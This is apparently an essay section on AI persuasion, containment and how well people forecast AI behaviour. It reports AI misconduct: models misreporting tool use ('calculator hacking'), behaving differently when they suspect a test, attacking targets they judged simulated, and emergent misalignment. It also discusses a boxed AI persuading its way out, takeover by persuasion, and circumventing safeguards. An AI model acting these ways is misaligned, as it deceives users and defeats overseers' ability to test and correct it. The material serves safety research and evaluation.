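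Operators can deliberately limit how much an AI can communicate. An AI that may only choose one of four answers conveys two bits of information per question. Over a hundred questions, that is 200 bits, or roughly 25 characters of text, which is too little to make a long argument or build a friendly relationship. The AI could still pick a wrong answer, and it would be far less useful than a chatbot. Arbital's *Strong uncontainability* asks how confident anyone could be that an AI is contained if it lacks a rich way to communicate, and leaves open whether that confidence should be closer to 20% or 80%.

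Physical laws bind every agent too. The same article gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Well-tested chemistry gives good reason to think no intelligence could do this. Persuasion has more mundane limits. A message cannot directly affect someone who never receives it, and people need time to read a page, whoever wrote it.

Even a superhuman player can lose because it lacks information. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game better than any human. As Black, Obscuro occasionally advances the same pawn on its first two moves without seeing that White's queen is attacking its king. White then takes the king and wins, so any beginner who makes the same moves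 as White has a small chance of beating Obscuro.

Obscuro's designers built it to play a strategy that holds up against a perfect opponent, and such a strategy sometimes takes risks that would be unnecessary against a weak one. An AI trying to persuade an official faces a similar kind of hidden information. It may not know what the official has already heard or whom the official will ask for advice.

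The remaining constraint on an agent is other people, who can refuse, retaliate or compete, and this can make the agent easier to predict. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Nick Bostrom argues that if several independent agents compete, some of their behaviour should follow from economic rationality. For example, an AI company's sales chatbot will probably try to sell things, however sophisticated it becomes.

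### How simple strategies beat superhuman Go programs

Experiments with Go programs show how a more capable player can lose, even though the chess example suggests that its victory is a safe forecast. KataGo is a freely available program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes another program trained solely to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how the copy would respond in any position.

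The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo already much stronger than the best humans. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It was a poor Go player that amateurs could beat. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

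One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from records of these games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The researcher won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. The researcher could predict one of KataGo's worst moves despite being unable to predict its best ones.

Based on ratings, one would have wrongly expected KataGo, which beats professionals, to almost never lose to a player that amateurs can beat. Ratings are based on results against the usual opponents, and nobody had played KataGo the way this player did, although enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years.

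The weakness was also hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained attackers defeated all of them. KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring trick to its training, which stopped the original attacker. But a retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, then won 81% of games against it when it searched fewer positions per move.

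Language models have exploitable weaknesses as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a study that found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. An overseer who can't foresee a persuasive AI's best arguments might therefore still find a question that exposes what it is doing. But the Go attackers had a frozen copy of the program, unlimited attempts and nothing to lose. Developers testing a model have much the same advantages, while a minister talking to one has none of them.

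People may also have blind spots that a search could find. An AI can't reset a person and try again as often as it likes, as the attacker could with KataGo. But it could try different approaches on many similar people, and an assistant with millions of users comes closest to being able to do this.

### From the chessboard to human psychology

Chess has fixed rules and a known goal, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to influence a person, so unforeseen methods are more likely in persuasion. In Arbital's example, someone from the tenth century could understand cooling a house with water from a stream, but would not expect an air conditioner to work even after seeing the blueprint, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature. In a domain like this, people can fail to recognise a winning strategy even when they see it. *Strong uncontainability* suggests that human psychology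 is such a domain, since it is complicated, has many unknown pathways and has produced surprising discoveries before.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* concludes that people may be unable to put a low upper limit on a more capable agent's success. That seems right, but being unable to rule out a high level of success is little evidence of how likely it is.

So far, AI seems to persuade people by methods that human experts can recognise. In the contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, its lead over expert debaters seemed to come from supplying more facts faster, which any debater would recognise as a sensible approach. This advantage fits what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, better than it fits his stronger kind, which differs in more than speed. There is one small sign that experts understand persuasion poorly, since instructions based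 on two well-known theories of persuasion did worse in earlier experiments by Hackenburg's team than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

Poor knowledge of psychology also makes an AI's plans less reliable. A very capable AI would presumably understand people better than psychologists do, but it might still be unable to predict particular reactions, just as a meteorologist can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months away. To learn how people react, the AI has to try things on them and wait for the results.

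Vinge illustrates persuasion by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that after some years the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that led to freedom. But if the masters take a minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits almost two years for the answer. The prisoner has plenty of time to plan but gets very little feedback, so most of the plan depends on guesses about how the masters will react.

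A plan becomes more likely to fail with each person who must agree to it. If each of ten people has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An AI that can ask someone else after a refusal would do better. With three suitable people to approach at each of the ten steps, the chance of success rises to 99%. But the AI would make about 11 approaches on average and be refused about once, and anyone who refuses might report it.

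### Forecasts of takeover by persuasion

People often cite unpredictability as a reason to expect the worst. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone. They expect humanity to lose partly because such a system could discover strategies no human can currently anticipate. Their main scenario relies on theft of the AI's own code, a pandemic and new technology, but people also apply the argument from unpredictability to an AI that gains power through persuasion.

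Kraus thinks such confidence is premature, because intelligence is not the same as power and an AI might have to defeat billions of people and other AI systems trying to stop it. He is equally unconvinced by sceptics who think the matter is settled.

The forum post *The Futility of Intelligence* suggests testing such forecasts by deleting the word "intelligence" and checking whether the meaning changes. "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to persuade people to give it power" becomes "the AI will persuade people to give it power". Both versions leave out the same details, including who these people are and what power they have to give.

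The test is too strict in one respect, since "Stockfish will beat you" also includes no mechanism and is about as safe as a forecast can be. We can be confident in it because we know the rules and the goal of chess, and because Stockfish has a long record of beating people. None of this is true of taking over a country by persuasion. The closest thing to a record is a set of short text conversations in which AI moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100. Those results support a forecast that AI will do better than human strangers in another such conversation, but not 99% confidence about a struggle against institutions and rivals over several years.

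The same gap is a problem for sceptics. Failing to think of a way to persuade a particular minister is only weak evidence that no way exists, just as KataGo's users could not conclude that it was safe from amateurs because they knew of no way for an amateur to beat it. Both sides would have stronger arguments if they named the people an AI would have to persuade, what it would need them to do, and who could contradict it.

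## How well people have predicted AI behaviour and persuasion so far

Confident forecasts about AI persuasion deserve more trust if similar forecasts have come true. So far, people have predicted broad trends and common kinds of model behaviour fairly well, but they have been poor at picking which messages will persuade and at predicting new kinds of behaviour.

### Picking the message that persuades

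*Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (Yale University, 2024) describes how David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and two colleagues tested whether people who persuade for a living know what works. The team collected 172 written messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, and measured how far each one moved opinion in a survey experiment with 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and 21,247 members of the public, to predict the results.

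Professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which political messages would succeed, according to The Democratic Strategist's *Predicting Success of Political Messages Is a Challenge*. The professionals made 22,763 predictions and the public made 63,442. Neither experience nor knowledge of the issue helped the professionals. The public expected larger effects than the professionals did, but once the researchers adjusted for this, the professionals were not meaningfully more accurate.

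Some of the apparent errors may come from noise in the survey used to score the predictions. The survey produced 67,215 ratings, at most about 390 per message on average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and one message is truly one point more persuasive than another, a survey of this size would rank the two correctly only about 71% of the time. Even a forecaster who knew the true order would be marked wrong on the rest. This noise lowers everyone's score, but it is unlikely to hide a large professional advantage.

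Forecasters did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022), in which 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. The predictions correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. The forecasters also expected the messages to work better on Democrats than on Republicans, but the messages had little effect on Democrats.

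An overseer who finds an AI's messages unconvincing has little evidence that they won't persuade other people. Kalla advises campaigns to test their messages in survey experiments instead of trusting their instincts, and the same applies to anyone checking a chatbot. Software can also learn to predict people's reactions better than guesswork. The reward model that Hackenburg's team trained on past conversations did this well enough to add more than two points to the persuasive effect of openly available models.

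### Whether people notice that an AI has moved them

People seem to have some idea of what persuaded them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. The researchers then asked 584 people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive, and 474 others why the AI had failed to persuade them. The first group mostly named facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own case, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. The second group complained of weak evidence and bias.

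These accounts agree with the experiments in which supplying facts worked best. But they are weak evidence that people know what persuaded them, because "the facts convinced me" is also the most flattering explanation a person can give.

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues offer a more direct check. Across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with how far their opinions moved. With only 15 versions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.96. Asking a few hundred users how much they learned might therefore be a cheap way to find out which of several chatbots changes opinions most. But the correlation compares group averages, in which individual misjudgements largely cancel, so it doesn't show that any one person can tell how far their own opinion has moved.

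People are probably less aware of being persuaded when the persuasion is part of something else. The data analysts who worked with Claude Code repeated its arguments but seldom mentioned it as an influence. No study seems to have asked people beforehand how much an AI would persuade them and then compared their predictions with the results. The closest evidence is from the Yale study, in which members of the public overestimated how easily other people could be persuaded.

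### Altman's forecast and the fear of personal targeting

In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and said this might lead to some very strange outcomes. Tadepalli quotes the post to show that people at the top of the industry worry about persuasive AI.

Altman didn't say what would count as superhuman, but on a narrow reading the first half of his forecast has come true. When he wrote, AI was roughly as persuasive as ordinary people. By the middle of 2026, leading models had beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations, but they were not yet superhuman in general. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, Anthropic judged its most capable model to be well below its own researchers and engineers at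 AI research. Whether superhuman persuasion came "well before" general superhuman ability depends on when that general ability arrives.

Linch sets a much higher bar for superhuman persuasion. An AI would have to be meaningfully better, in several important respects, than the best humans at what they do best, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person or Henry Kissinger conducting diplomacy. AI has not met that bar. Linch also thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cyber security, which makes forecasts about persuasion harder to score.

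The GPT-4o flattery episode in 2025 counts as a strange outcome, but it came from training that rewarded approval more than from skill at changing minds. Altman's forecast also concerned only ability, which turned out to be a poor guide to influence. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion had a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Elon Musk similarly predicted in October 2026 that super-persuasive AI would "one-shot" many people, perhaps including him. Like Altman's forecast, his has no date or definition, so it will be just as hard to score.

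The prediction that personal targeting would be the main danger has been less accurate. In the largest test, a short personal profile of the reader added less than half a point out of 100 to the persuasive effect. The prediction gained force in 2018, when newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used data from tens of millions of Facebook users to profile voters. Many people then assumed that AI would persuade by matching each message to its reader's weaknesses. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, thinks people make this mistake because they regard all persuasion as manipulation, so they look for a hidden trick and overlook the plainer explanation that facts and evidence persuade.

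Stafford is right about the short profiles that researchers have tried, though much richer ones remain untested.

### The surprise of emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, this model also gave harmful advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

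The team had found this by accident. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers judged the real results highly surprising. Asking before publication matters because people who already know a result tend to feel that they would have predicted it.

The survey collected ratings of surprise rather than probabilities, so it can't show how far off the experts were. It is also weak evidence of how often experts are surprised, since a team is much more likely to run such a survey when its own results have surprised it. It does show that a small amount of training can cause an important change in behaviour that specialists don't expect. Knowing about the effect has since made similar ones easier to look for. For example, researchers have found that training a model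 on harmless persuasive texts makes it more inclined to persuade people on harmful topics.

### Guessing which questions a model will get right

Most users decide what to trust an AI with by watching it answer a few questions and generalising, not by reading safety tests. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising this way. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, arithmetic and moral philosophy.

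For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. People revised their estimates more often after wrong answers than after right ones, and the revisions sometimes misled them. People who saw a model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong. It also solved one puzzle about football players swapping positions but failed another that was almost identical.

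Vafa and colleagues then used a program trained on these examples to estimate how well people's confidence would match the answers of eight models. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1, when right and wrong answers counted equally. Its score fell to 0.379, the worst of the eight, when wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for someone who needs to be 99% sure. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

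That conclusion rests on a small difference. When wrong answers counted heavily, the best score was only 0.392, for a small model called Alpaca. The score in that case is roughly one minus people's average confidence that the model would be right on the questions it got wrong. By that estimate, people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on those questions and Alpaca about 61%, so they were bad at foreseeing either model's mistakes. All eight models are now old, but the larger ones were already much better than the smaller ones, and their errors were no easier to anticipate.

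A model's abilities are uneven in ways that a person's usually are not. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that a small change in wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake, so a model can be very good on average and still hard to rely on for a particular question. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on an AI that fails at easy tasks than on one that fails at hard tasks. Its 577 participants could use an AI to draw diagrams, and the AI made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, on either easy or hard diagrams. People used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

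Users seem to keep a rough tally of how often an AI has been right and wrong. This is a poor defence against an adviser that is nearly always right, because the tally doesn't help them tell which of its next answers to doubt.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to generalise to new tasks. Testers would measure a system's underlying abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and compare them with what a task requires. In the same way, knowing that an athlete can jump at most two metres is enough to predict failure at three. The approach should work best where abilities and requirements are easy to measure on the same scale. It is harder to apply to persuading a particular person, because it is unclear what that task requires.

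### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

A small test will usually miss a rare behaviour if testers record only whether it occurred. A model that refuses a harmful request 999 times may comply on the thousandth attempt, so every question has some probability of producing the bad answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures that probability for each question, then examines how the highest probability grows as the number of questions increases.

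They found that *p*, the probability for the worst of *n* questions, grows in a regular way, with −log *p* shrinking by roughly the same proportion each time *n* becomes ten times larger. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements. The exponent falls by a third between them, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes it keeps falling by a third.

| Number of questions | Chance of a bad answer to the worst one |
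|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues' method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. When they used 900 requests for dangerous information to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for such requests, the figure was 72%. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, though a model may not act the way it answers.

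A factor of ten is a wide margin, since with a forecast of 1 in 1,000 the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But a test that found no cases would give no estimate at all. A more serious limit is that the method assumes users will keep asking the same kinds of questions, while people who want a harmful answer change their questions to whatever works.

Researchers at OpenAI forecast more ordinary misbehaviour by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, worked with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases:

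1. They took conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. A model that OpenAI had not yet released wrote the next reply.
3. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. After the release, the team applied the same checks to real conversations and compared the rates.

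When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's established tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, covered only some of these kinds of misbehaviour. On those, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the established tests.

For GPT-5.4, the team also compared the replays with a much simpler forecast that was harder to beat, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The replays were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average, largely because many of the rates barely changed. Of the 20 rates, 11 changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the replays were closer for 8 of those. Common behaviour is thus fairly predictable, but partly because successive models resemble each other.

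The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team attributes the error to differences between the replay and the real product, and expects it can fix most of them. An automated check of replayed conversations would have revealed this behaviour before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but the team established this only afterwards and for a single behaviour.

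Replays are least informative about the cases that matter most for persuasion. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The new model also writes only a single reply, so replays can't measure influence that an assistant builds up over weeks.

### Models that suspect a test

Replays have the increasingly important advantage that models rarely take them for tests. The OpenAI team had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to that for real ones. Without being asked, however, GPT-5.2 openly reasoned that it might be under evaluation in only 1.2% to 26.8% of runs of the standard alignment tests.

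Newer models suspect far more often that they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic says this frequent suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

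The danger is easy to put into a formula. If a model suspects a test in a share *a* of test runs, then

*measured rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)*

Suppose a model misleads people in 2% of conversations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 43% of test conversations, the measured rate will be 1.1%. If it suspects one in 96% of them, the measured rate will be 0.08%, which is 1/25 of the 2% rate.

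This is a worst case, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic has tried to measure how often this suspicion affects what a model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a real choice it made. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction the choices changed or by how much. Without that information, nobody outside the company can correct the test results.

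Suspecting a test could make a model behave better, or it could make it behave worse if the model concludes that nobody real will get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July 2026 incident and found that the model often decided on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Asking a model what it would do therefore cannot replace observing its behaviour.

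Specialists anticipated some of the decline in how easily AI systems can be monitored. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used interviews with 25 experts to describe how AI systems might become harder to oversee. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

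In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cyber-security tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published the month before, lists among the limits of its assessment that models' tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that models' awareness of being tested might be more common than the company believes.

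### What the better forecasts had in common

The forecasts that held up mostly extrapolated from past observations of the same thing. Researchers could predict how often the next model would show a familiar fault from how often the last one did, and experts could foresee oversight getting harder because it already was. Forecasts failed when no such record existed, as with emergent misalignment, or when people relied on intuition instead of measurements, as with personal targeting and the campaign messages. Forecasts of rare actions fall in between. Good methods can now estimate how often some of these actions occur to within a factor of ten, if users and models keep behaving as they did in the test.
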